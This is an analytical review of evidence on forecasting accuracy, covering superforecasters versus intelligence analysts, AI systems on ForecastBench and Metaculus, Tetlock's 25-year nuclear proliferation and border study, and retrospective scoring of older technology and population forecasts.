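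Forecasts made with these methods beat those of the rival groups by 35% to 72%, according to two executives of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. But each tournament year lasted only about nine months, and most questions closed within about a year. One was whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. Frequent updating helps on such a question because relevant news comes out every week.

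### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts?

The project is best known for the claim that its top forecasters did about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst who could read intercepts. The columnist David Ignatius wrote this in the Washington Post in November 2013, and *Book Review* repeats the figure. Many readers took it as proof that talented generalists outperform specialists.

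*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and the research consultancy Arb, calls the 30% claim a common misconception. The claim's usual source is a study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the IARPA tournament, and colleagues. They compared the Good Judgment Project's best method for combining forecasts with a prediction market, in which intelligence analysts bet on the same events and the resulting price served as a probability.

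In *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler confirm the correction on behalf of Good Judgment. The company sells forecasts and had described the result imprecisely on its website. The project's method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market over 139 questions, but it drew on ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters, and nobody has data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts. Ignatius is also unlikely to have relied on the full study, because fewer than a fifth of its questions had closed when his column appeared.

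Much of the advantage may have come from how the forecasters' answers were combined. When the Good Judgment Project's forecasters traded in a market of their own, they did about as well as the analysts did in theirs. The simple average of the forecasters' answers did notably worse than the analysts' market. The winning method was also one of several that Goldstein's team compared after the event, which usually makes the best method look better than it is, although others came within 2% of it. The gap might have narrowed a good deal if someone had weighted and extremized the analysts' answers in the same way.

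It is also unclear whether the analysts were acting as domain experts. A commenter on the review, who had co-written a white paper on forecasting in government, pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the rouble. Some analysts may have treated the market as a game or a break from work.

Few other studies address the question. In the one Arb's reviewers thought was best, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did better by about 3%. With only 33% confidence, technicalities and colleagues concluded that expertise plus basic training and regular practice is enough to match the best forecasters. They also thought that knowledge might help more in complex subjects such as machine learning.

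The project therefore gives no good reason to replace specialists with generalists. It provides stronger evidence that training, practice and scoring improve forecasts, and most specialists have had none of these. The same commenter valued forecasting platforms mainly as a more reliable way to find real experts than looking for a doctorate. That would help Goldman's layperson, but only on subjects where questions resolve soon enough for forecasters to build a record.

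### AI forecasters catch up

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares how accurately AI systems and superforecasters assign probabilities to real events. In October 2025 the superforecasters still led, by a margin that Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger called modest in *How well can large language models predict the future?* A month later *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported results statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', but the system's developers had tested it on questions whose answers were already known, so those answers may have leaked into its forecasts.

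The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems had matched superforecasters on the live benchmark by July 2026. The leader, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Its p-value in the overall comparison was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least this large in the same direction would appear by chance 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of about 0.15.

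A high p-value shows only that the data cannot distinguish two forecasters, not that they are equally accurate. The comparison also rests on little human data. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 39 superforecasters answered the questions once, on 21 July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. The AI systems have faced thousands of later questions, so the institute has to estimate how the humans would have done on those, and it warns that the estimate becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

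Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their method. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its own project's experiments support the point about teamwork.

Every forecaster also saw a recent market price before answering the market questions. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than if they had copied that price. None demonstrably beat it once he allowed for running so many tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the price would have scored about 71. Half of the market questions also had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders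 considered them almost settled.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a separate contest that avoids the problem of the old human scores, because its professional forecasters and the best AI systems answer the same new questions each season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of them still ranked above every individual system in the summer of 2026.

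The best AI systems now roughly match the best people on short-range questions. A year before *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with Preseen, a company that builds such systems, had argued that they could not compete. He now thinks their great advantage is speed, since a system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, and can ground almost every part of a forecast in base rates. This advantage depends on having relevant records to search, and an event with no precedent has none.

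The match also does not hold for every kind of question. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts, the kind policymakers most need. Experts he spoke to expected the systems to improve gradually but thought they still trailed top superforecasters.

### Horizons longer than a few years

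All of these records cover only short horizons. Most of the Good Judgment Project's questions closed within a year. The superforecaster answers from July 2024 that ForecastBench had scored by August 2026 had horizons of at most about two years, and the comparison does not include questions with later dates.

The best argument for trusting these forecasters over longer horizons comes from Tetlock's first study. People who did well on its short-term questions also did well on its long-term ones, and the foxes kept their lead over the hedgehogs. But few of those questions were about events more than five years away. Some forecasters can also remain better than others when none is accurate enough to be useful. The person who best predicts next year's elections may also be the best at predicting events in 2060, but still do no better than chance on those.

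Some of the habits that make superforecasters accurate should matter less over such long periods. Forecasters can't revise a forecast weekly when the relevant news is twenty years off, or learn from mistakes that have not yet come to light. Other habits, such as starting from comparable cases and judging an event more likely over a longer period, could still help, though none of the tournaments measured how much.

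For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked two AI systems for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The systems gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on the wording. Their agreement is reassuring, but all three may have relied on the same history of failed vaccines, and nobody can score them until 2040. The systems also gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, which Alexander's own movement was spending heavily to bring about. He kept hoping for the treaty because he thought the question lay outside the range where such forecasters have proved themselves. He may be right, but he admitted that he had rejected their advice the first time it really challenged him.

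## Can specialists see 25 years ahead in world politics?

For his first study, Tetlock asked small groups of forecasters in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years away, so he could not yet score some of the answers when he published it. Few people expected anyone to show skill at that distance. After the last 25-year period ended in 2022, Tetlock scored the answers with Christopher Karvetski, Ville Satopää and Kevin Chen. They write that all previous evidence of long-range skill in forecasting world politics was anecdotal.

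The forecasts concern which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders run, both of which change slowly. The researchers chose these topics as candidates for the "Goldilocks zone" of difficulty. They compare the task to that of a structural engineer, who can't say when a house will slide down a hill but can say how fast the risk grows given the slope, the soil and the foundations.

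### What the forecasters had to predict

The 1988 group had 13 members, four of them experts on nuclear proliferation. The 1997 group had 34, including 11 proliferation experts and nine experts on borders and secession. The others were highly educated generalists. Participants classified themselves as experts or not. In 1988 an expert was someone who agreed that nuclear weapons had taken up a good part of their career. In 1997 it was someone who chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which the instructions reserved for people who had written about the subject.

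The proliferation question was how likely a country was to declare officially, within 5, 10 and 25 years, that it had nuclear weapons, and to confirm it with a test explosion. Each group judged 21 countries, for a total of 42 questions at each horizon. At 25 years, the answer was yes for five of the 42, a base rate of 12%. Those five involved only three countries, India and Pakistan, which tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea, which did so in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea count twice because both groups judged them.

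Only the 1997 group answered the 40 questions about borders, which covered secession and changes to the boundary between two states. Nine of the 40 changes (23%) happened within 25 years, and seven of the nine involved Ethiopia, Russia or Serbia.

Forecasters used the main study's coarse scale, with steps of 0.1, and were told to round anything closer to 0 than to 0.1 down to 0. As a result, 65% of their judgments were zeros. They also worked fast, with most finishing the proliferation questions in about an hour, or roughly one probability a minute.

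Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two baselines. One always predicts "no change", so it gives every event a 0% chance. The other gives every event the base rate for its horizon, for example 12% for each candidate at 25 years. This second baseline is hard to beat because it relies on hindsight, like the contemporary base rate in the main study.

### An edge on bombs but not on borders

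The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Subject and horizon | Share of events that happened | "No change" | Base rate | Generalists | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
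| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over all three horizons, the proliferation experts averaged 0.034 and the generalists 0.057. On borders, the experts averaged 0.097 and the generalists 0.092, which was not a statistically significant difference. The proliferation result differs from the main study, where specialists gained almost nothing from working in their own field.

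Both groups were well calibrated, and the proliferation experts' advantage came almost entirely from discrimination, meaning that they were much better at telling which countries would go nuclear. In their reply to three commentaries on the study, Tetlock and colleagues measure discrimination with the area under the curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen forecast about an event that happened is higher than a randomly chosen forecast about one that didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The proliferation experts scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while the generalists scored 0.93 and 0.89, so the experts' lead widened at the longer range. On borders, both groups fell from 0.86 at five years to 0.75 at 25.

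The curve plots the share of real events that a government would catch against the share of false alarms it would suffer, for every probability at which it might decide to act. In an example from Tetlock and colleagues, a government that acted whenever an expert's five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of proliferation events, with false alarms in 4% of the other cases. The 82% is based on a single country. Pakistan was the only candidate that proliferated within five years of a forecast, and nine of the 11 experts who judged it in 1997 were right.

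The researchers had expected proliferation experts to exaggerate the danger, because the danger makes their work important. Among forecasts above 50%, 23% of the experts' were false alarms, compared with 45% of the generalists'. Both groups overestimated proliferation at 25 years, the experts by about four percentage points on average and the generalists by about six. On borders, both experts and generalists expected too little change. These figures don't support the suspicion that specialists inflate the threats they study.

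The averages for single countries show where the experts gained. These are the 25-year forecasts, with the 1988 and 1997 groups combined.

| Country | Outcome | Experts | Generalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Tested in 1998 | 75% | 54% |
| North Korea | Tested in 2006 | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan | Tested in 1998 | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | Did not test | 52% | 46% |
| Iraq | Did not test | 37% | 49% |
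| Saudi Arabia | Did not test | 6% | 14% |
| Germany | Did not test | 6% | 5% |
| Japan | Did not test | 5% | 10% |
| South Korea | Did not test | 5% | 10% |
| Egypt | Did not test | 4% | 8% |
| Taiwan | Did not test | 1% | 7% |
| Twelve other candidates | Did not test | 4% | 8% |

Most of these candidates were easy. The first five are a better test of skill because they were the only ones to which either group gave a serious chance. Calculated from the published averages and the spread of answers around them, the experts' Brier score on those five comes to just under 0.2 and the generalists' to about 0.28. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the generalists but worse than the experts. The experts therefore knew something about the hard cases, but much less than their overall score of 0.034 suggests.

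### How fast accuracy fell

Everyone's forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they reached. Each extra year added about 0.002 to the average Brier score on proliferation and about 0.005 on borders.

Some of this growth in error comes from the longer period rather than from worse foresight, because more events happen in 25 years than in five, and anyone can score well by answering "no" when almost nothing happens. The base-rate forecast measures this effect, since it involves no judgment about particular countries. Its error rose by about 0.08 between 5 and 25 years in both subjects, so the larger number of border changes can't explain why human accuracy fell faster on borders. The border forecasters' error was about a third smaller than the baseline's at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth smaller at 25. The proliferation experts' error was still about half the baseline's at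 25 years.

Few other records can show how accuracy changes with the time horizon, because the questions usually change too. The research organization Rethink Priorities analysed 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a website for hobby forecasters. Predictions about events less than a year away had an average Brier score of 0.162, while those about events more than five years away, only about 3% of the total, averaged 0.140. Lower scores are better, so the long-range predictions were more accurate, probably because people had asked easier questions about the distant future. Tetlock's forecasters judged the same countries at every horizon, which removes that problem.

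The closest thing to a second test is of a statistical model. In 2011 researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo published the probability of armed conflict in every country for each year up to 2050. Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk checked the forecasts for 2010 to 2018 in *Can We Predict Civil War?* (2021). If a forecast of at least 50% counts as predicting a war, the model predicted 30% of the wars, with a false alarm rate of 0.6%. With a threshold of 30%, it predicted nearly 70% of them, with a false alarm rate of 3.5%. The model was good at predicting which countries would have wars but poor at predicting when. It missed the wars that began in Libya and Syria in 2011, which followed political upheavals that its variables (poverty, education, population and past conflict) did not capture.

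*Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* (Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk 2021), the academic version of the evaluation, adds that the model missed some broader regional shifts. Hegre had also led the original forecasts, so the team was evaluating its own work, and an ongoing war is presumably easier to forecast than a new one. Still, the pattern fits the border results. Forecasters can often tell years ahead which places are fragile, even when they can't foresee the shock that destabilizes them.

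### Adding up risk over time

Long-range forecasters also have to combine yearly risks correctly. If the chance of nuclear war is a steady 1% each year, the cumulative risk over a century is 63.4%, by the formula 1 − (1 − f)^T, where f is the yearly risk and T is the number of years. Adding the yearly risks gives 100%, which is too high, and averaging them gives 1%, which is too low.

Tetlock and colleagues checked whether their forecasters followed this formula. They took each five-year forecast as f and calculated what the longer-range ones should have been. A forecast of 20% over five years implies 36% over ten and 67% over 25. The actual forecasts differed from the formula's by 8 percentage points on average, and from those given by simple addition by 10. Most forecasters who gave 10% or more for five years raised their estimates too little for longer periods. The proliferation experts,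 who were also the more accurate forecasters, came closest to the formula.

Tetlock and colleagues suspect that people stuck too close to their first number. That is plausible, but departing from the formula is not always a mistake, because the coarse scale alone could cause it. A forecaster who believed in a steady 4% risk every five years would have had to write 0 for five years, 0.1 for ten and 0.2 for 25. Those answers are consistent with one another, but the formula, starting from 0, predicts 0 throughout.

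The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows the yearly risk. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be 2% or zero. Her chance for the coming year is still 1%, but her chance for the century is only 43%. Each year without the event would be some evidence that the risk is zero, so later years add less to the total. Applying the formula to the average of an uncertain annual risk therefore gives too high a figure for the century.

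In 1997 the researchers also asked how likely it was that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The table compares each group's average answers with the values the formula gives when it starts from that group's ten-year figure.

| Horizon | Proliferation experts | Formula | Generalists | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
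| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The experts' averages follow the formula closely, while the generalists' fall below it. Disagreement may explain part of this shortfall. The generalists' ten-year answers varied much more than the experts' did, and an average of very different views rises more slowly than the formula does.

The experts scored better because they had thought nuclear war less likely than the other group had, and none had happened by 2022. They lose their lead when the forecasts are rescored as if one had happened. Their better record does not help in choosing between the two groups' forecasts for 2047 or 2097, which are almost the same.

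Forecasters who thought nuclear deterrence was robust gave lower chances of nuclear war, and this correlation strengthened from −0.55 for ten-year forecasts to −0.77 for hundred-year ones. Experts and generalists held much the same range of views on deterrence. So the hundred-year forecasts mostly reflect a general belief about how the world works and depend little on either group's knowledge of weapons programmes.

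### Why knowledge helped in one field

In *What is predictable?* (2024), Daniel Treisman, one of the three commentators, explained the contrast by what he calls causal regularity, meaning how reliably the same causes lead to the same result. As Tetlock and colleagues summarize his argument, expertise helps when regularity is moderate, because there are patterns but they take study to see. Attentive outsiders also get the answer right when causes are very regular, and nobody does when every case is peculiar.

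On this account, proliferation falls in the middle zone. A bomb needs fissile material, engineers, money and a government that wants it enough to accept the penalties, and a specialist can check on each. Border changes are harder for specialists to foresee because they have too many causes, including civil wars, invasions, referendums and negotiated settlements, and someone who knows Quebec well may know little about Eritrea. Treisman also denies that the near future is always easier to forecast. In his own research, the effect of economic development on democracy was more predictable over a long period than a short one.

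The knowledge that helped may have been fairly simple. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that answering a few questions would reproduce most of the experts' forecasts: whether a state has an active weapons programme, whether it sees a threat to its existence, whether alliances could reassure it, and whether outside pressure could make it stop. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. North Korea tested a weapon nine years later. The forecaster also thought that several Middle Eastern states had the means but that Israel and the United States were watching them. Most of the proliferation experts seem to have reasoned this way, but the outsiders did not.

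Treisman's idea is persuasive, but it was applied only after Tetlock and colleagues had their results, and nearly any pattern of wins and losses could be redescribed as high or low regularity. The idea can guide a listener only if it sorts subjects by regularity before the outcomes are known. Tetlock and colleagues propose testing it in a tournament running from 2024 to 2049, in which researchers would give generalists a checklist of the preconditions for a nuclear bomb. If the idea is right, the checklist should make the generalists nearly as good as experts at forecasting proliferation, while a similar checklist for borders should improve their forecasts little.

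Patterns in world politics can also change. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) re-examined a statistical model that had predicted political instability with great accuracy. The model was most accurate for 1995–2004, the period its makers had used to test it, and did fairly poorly afterwards. The Arab uprisings alone did not account for the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. A specialist who has learned the causes in one period may therefore make confident but wrong forecasts about the next.

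The other two commentators asked what the generalists had got wrong. Solingen (2024), in *Nuclear cascades or more of the same?*, suspected them of reasoning from a single theory, neorealism. According to this theory, states have no higher authority to protect them and cannot trust their allies forever, so they tend to acquire the strongest weapons they can. President Kennedy used similar reasoning when he foresaw 25 or more nuclear states, but by 2023 there were nine. If the generalists thought this way, they should have overestimated the chance that states with the means to build a bomb and hostile nuclear-armed neighbours would build one.

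Tetlock and colleagues list eight such states that did not test a weapon, and the generalists gave higher probabilities than the experts for six of them, all except Germany and Iran. Tetlock's group takes this as support for Solingen and concludes that the better proliferation forecasters were more like foxes than hedgehogs. But the generalists also gave twice the experts' probability to the twelve remaining candidates, which are not special cases in neorealism, and they gave lower probabilities than the experts to India and Pakistan, which fit the theory very well. A simpler explanation is that people who know less about the countries on a list give them more similar probabilities.

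Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, attributed the difference between the nuclear and border results to technical knowledge. A layperson following the news about Iran's centrifuges will misread how far the programme has got, and will tend to think a bomb is easier to build than it is. Border disputes require less technical background. He concluded from the border results that expertise "appears overrated", though half of the evidence he had suggested the opposite.

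Poast's larger complaint was about the questions. He argued that a good theory gives conditional answers, "yes if this, no if that", and that a bare probability leaves out the condition. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to instability, and many people count this as a failure because the great powers of western and central Europe stayed at peace. But Mearsheimer had stated in his first footnote that he was assuming the end of NATO, and NATO expanded instead. Poast therefore thinks the forecast was quite accurate. That is too generous, because a conditional forecast is not tested if its condition never comes about. He is right that the forecast has not failed either. Warnings about what will happen unless governments act often go untested for the same reason.

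### Radical Skeptics and Moderate Meliorists

Tetlock and colleagues present their results as evidence in a dispute between two idealized schools of thought. Radical Skeptics believe that small accidents can change the course of world politics, that nobody can detect these accidents in advance, and that forecasting beyond a few years is therefore futile. They attribute any long-range successes to luck. Moderate Meliorists believe that some subjects stay predictable for decades, depending on the period, the question and the forecaster's skill.

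Taken literally, the Skeptics' position does not fit the proliferation results. Tetlock and colleagues report that the experts kept their lead when only the hard cases were counted. This is their reply to a sceptic who might say that the experts won only by ruling out hopeless candidates such as Sweden and Nigeria, which any newspaper reader could have done. Their narrowest definition of a hard case is a weak test because it includes only the three countries that did acquire weapons, so a forecaster who gave every country a 100% chance would have come first. Their wider definitions, which add Iran and then other suspected countries, are fairer, and the experts led on those too.

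The experts also stay ahead when some outcomes are rescored as if history had gone differently. Iran came close to getting a bomb, and the experts had given it a slightly higher chance of getting one than the generalists had. Their advantage grows a little if Iran is rescored as a nuclear state. It shrinks but does not disappear if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya are rescored as well.

Luck is harder to rule out than the reported statistics imply. The test that favours the proliferation experts has a p-value below 0.001, but it treats 126 scores as separate evidence. Those scores come from 23 candidates, each judged at three horizons and many in both years, and only three candidates ever changed status. The same few experts judged nearly all of them. Experts won on only one of the two subjects, so chance remains a real possibility, as Tetlock and colleagues concede.

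They acknowledge the other weaknesses. They chose questions that gave forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the years after 1997 as placid. The coarse scale left 65% of answers at zero and hid differences between small risks, as it had in the main study. The hurry probably made everyone's forecasts worse, so a slower study might find more skill. But the hurry doesn't excuse the border experts in particular, because the generalists were rushed too.

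Of these limits, the choice of subject matters more for distant dangers than the small number of experts, because a larger sample would not fix it. The proliferation experts were forecasting something that had already happened several times, by known methods, in countries that intelligence agencies were watching. Their success is good evidence that a 25-year horizon does not by itself make expertise useless, but it gives much less reason to expect the same success from specialists whose subject has no such history.

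Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to the growth of error and extended it. On this projection, it takes just over 50 years for border forecasters to become no better than someone who always says 50%, while proliferation experts continue to do much better than that for a century. The projection deserves little weight. It rests on three time horizons, and the curve rises towards a Brier score of 1, which a forecaster can reach only by being certain and wrong every time. Always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25. The curve also assumes that the causes at work between 1988 and 2022 will continue to work in the same way, which the Skeptics deny.

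Either school could explain away almost any result of this kind. Meliorists could blame a failure on the study's conditions, and Skeptics could call a success a fluke. Tetlock and colleagues therefore propose that the two sides design studies together and stake their reputations on the results in advance.

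## How did older forecasts of technology and society turn out?

A tournament that starts now cannot score 25-year forecasts until the 2050s. It is quicker to check the predictions in old reports against what happened. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried this for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He found a few earlier evaluations and commissioned a new one. His main finding was that it is difficult to learn much of value from any of them, and most of his reasons would apply equally to warnings published today.

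### Checking 435 forecasts

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which Muehlhauser commissioned, draws 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. These include *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a warning about economic growth on a finite planet, and the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (1990). According to Open Philanthropy's notes on the study, Muehlhauser chose documents whose authors seemed to have worked hard and to understand how difficult long-range forecasting is, so the sample represents serious attempts rather than typical ones.

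Mullins's researchers looked for evidence of whether and when each event had happened, and found enough for 435 forecasts. They counted a forecast as a success if the event missed the predicted date by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. A forecast made in 1990 about 2000, for example, succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. If a forecast gave its own range of dates, the event had to fall inside it. Of the 435 forecasts, 152 (35%) succeeded. More than half of the events happened at some point, but many came too early or too late.

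| Group | Forecasts checked | Came true on time |
|---|---|---|
| Method: extrapolating measured trends | 80 | 48% |
| Method: judging trends qualitatively | 37 | 41% |
| Method: models | 109 | 38% |
| Method: scenarios and games | 133 | 30% |
| Method: expert opinion | 61 | 16% |
| Subject: demographics | 135 | 41% |
| Subject: natural resources | 25 | 40% |
| Subject: technology | 128 | 37% |
| Subject: energy | 32 | 31% |
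| Subject: environment | 24 | 29% |
| Subject: economy | 91 | 19% |
| Horizon: 10 years | 47 | 34% |
| Horizon: 11–20 years | 128 | 33% |
| Horizon: more than 20 years | 260 | 36% |

The success rate is flat across the last three rows, even though the rule becomes more lenient as the horizon grows. An event forecast ten years ahead has a six-year window in which to happen, and one forecast thirty years ahead has an eighteen-year window. If the typical error had stayed the same number of years, the success rate should have risen. A flat rate is consistent with errors that grew in proportion to the horizon, so it does not show that forecasts stay equally accurate at longer horizons.

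Tetlock's first study is better evidence on this point, and it found a smaller decline in accuracy than people often suppose. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes at one or two years and about 13% at longer range, mostly three to five years.

Mullins concluded that every forecasting method beats an uninformed guess, but the study's results don't support this for expert opinion. Expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time after Mullins removed outliers, while an uninformed guess would succeed 21% of the time on the study's assumptions. The statistical test also couldn't show that any method was better than guessing, only that it was worse.

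However, all but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single RAND report of 1964. Mullins's researchers found some of its forecasts so odd that they suspected they had misunderstood them. One was that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942. The 16% is therefore essentially one report's score, and is weak evidence about experts in general.

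The success of trend extrapolation also owes a lot to one document, NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which got 19 of its 28 forecasts right. The other trend-based documents got 19 of 50 right (38%), the same rate as for models. NASA was partly forecasting its own plans, and an organization that controls a budget can more easily predict how the money will be spent. Mullins's researchers needed a moderate amount of interpretation to judge 79% of the forecasts in *Outlook for Space*, a higher share than for any other document.

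### Vague words, missing probabilities and lost evidence

Many old forecasts cannot be scored fairly. Muehlhauser quotes one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Whether that came true depends on what counts as reliable. Another was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. If wide access means thousands of users, the forecast came true decades earlier than if it means billions.

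Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check. Mullins found forecasts about Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, which no longer exist, and about gross national product, a measure that had fallen out of use. This probably biases the record, because an upheaval that breaks up a country will make many forecasts about it both wrong and harder to score. The researchers could not verify 43% of the usable forecasts, and those they did verify may have come disproportionately from the parts of the world that changed least.

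People also remember old forecasts selectively. Muehlhauser observes that writers who think long-range forecasting is feasible list a few prescient forecasts, while those who think it hopeless list a few badly wrong ones. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known forecasting exercises ever went back to check the results, so the forecasters had little reason to fear being wrong.

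The most serious omission from older forecasts is numerical probabilities. *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, listed technologies that they considered very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that eight judges later assessed 100 of these forecasts and found about 45% accurate. Muehlhauser took "very likely" to mean 90% to 95% and concluded that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident. If each forecast is assigned a probability of 90%, the average Brier score is about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

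Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, draws a different lesson from the same 45% hit rate. He accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but rejects the complaint that they could not make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. The distinction is sound, and it matches Tetlock's finding that experts' overconfidence can hide real knowledge. But a 45% hit rate is impressive only if the predictions were difficult, and neither the book nor its judges provided a baseline for measuring that difficulty.

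### How the judge changes the score

Military technology has the best record of any subject in these studies. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) evaluated forecasts from the 1990s of the weapons and equipment that would appear by 2020, and rated them quite accurate. A later summary, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), put their accuracy at 76% or better, depending on what counts as accurate. Mullins's figure for technology forecasts was 37%.

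Part of the gap may come from how a correct forecast is defined. A forecast of a weapon "by 2020" is correct if the weapon appears at any time before then, while Mullins also marked forecasts wrong when their events came too early. Part probably comes from the subject. Kott explains in War on the Rocks that a major weapon commonly takes about two decades to go from concept to first use, after ten or more years of basic science. Much of the equipment of 2020 must therefore have existed as research or plans in the 1990s, when a well-informed specialist could have known about it. Kott also reports that accuracy differed sharply between military technologies for gathering and processing information and other military technologies. The average of 76% for equipment that armies had decided to develop is a poor guide to the accuracy of forecasts about inventions that nobody has begun.

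Arb Research scored predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the work because critics dismissed his arguments about advanced AI by saying that futurists are always wrong. He chose the three writers because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, not for any successful prediction. The researchers searched about a third of the writers' nonfiction and none of their fiction. They scored each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and counted near misses as ambiguous.

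The table gives the share of correct predictions among those made at least 30 years ahead. The third column counts ambiguous predictions as wrong, and the other columns leave them out.

| Writer | All predictions | Ambiguous ones counted as wrong | Technology only | Difficult only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% | 35% | 73% | 48% |
| Clarke | 47% | 40% | 51% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 32% | 28% | 41% | 6% |

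*Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022) rates the science fiction writers' forecasts as not great but not terrible. Some of the hits are striking. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a crewed expedition. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the surface. Heinlein predicted both that the common cold would still have no cure and that medicine would conquer it. Anyone who makes both predictions is sure to be right half the time, and readers can't detect the contradiction from the hit rate alone.

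The figures for difficult predictions are meant to address that problem. Scorers rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on), and the last column counts only those rated 4 or 5. That column covers few predictions (21 for Asimov, 24 for Clarke and 17 for Heinlein), and people find it hard to judge how surprising something was once they know it happened. Most of the predictions also lacked clear dates, so Arb usually assigned them the author's average horizon. The study is good evidence that a thoughtful person's technological guesses can come true decades later, but weak evidence about when they will.

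The inventor Ray Kurzweil's record varies even more depending on who judges it. Admirers often say he was right 86% of the time, but on a strict reading of the same list, only 7% of the predictions came true as written. Karnofsky describes two gentler evaluations, which allowed verdicts of "weakly true" and "weakly false". Of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009, about as many were judged at least weakly true as at least weakly false. Of his 1999 predictions about 2019, almost three times as many were judged false as true. Different people did the judging, but the difference is still a reason not to read too much into Mullins's flat success rates.

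### Population and temperature

Long-range forecasts should be most trustworthy when they concern processes that scientists measure closely and whose causes change slowly. World population is the standard example. Muehlhauser quotes a forecast from 1980 that the population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. Most of the people who would be alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980, and demographers could count them. The population grew by half, to about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was roughly 4% too high.

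Yet in Mullins's data, demographic forecasts succeeded only 41% of the time. They did clearly better than economic forecasts, but their small lead over technology forecasts could have been due to chance. One reason for the low success rate is that many of them covered areas smaller than the whole world. The United Nations' 1969 projections of urban and rural population were right in 17 cases out of 40. Cities grow through migration as well as births, and several forecasts about cities didn't say whether they included the suburbs.

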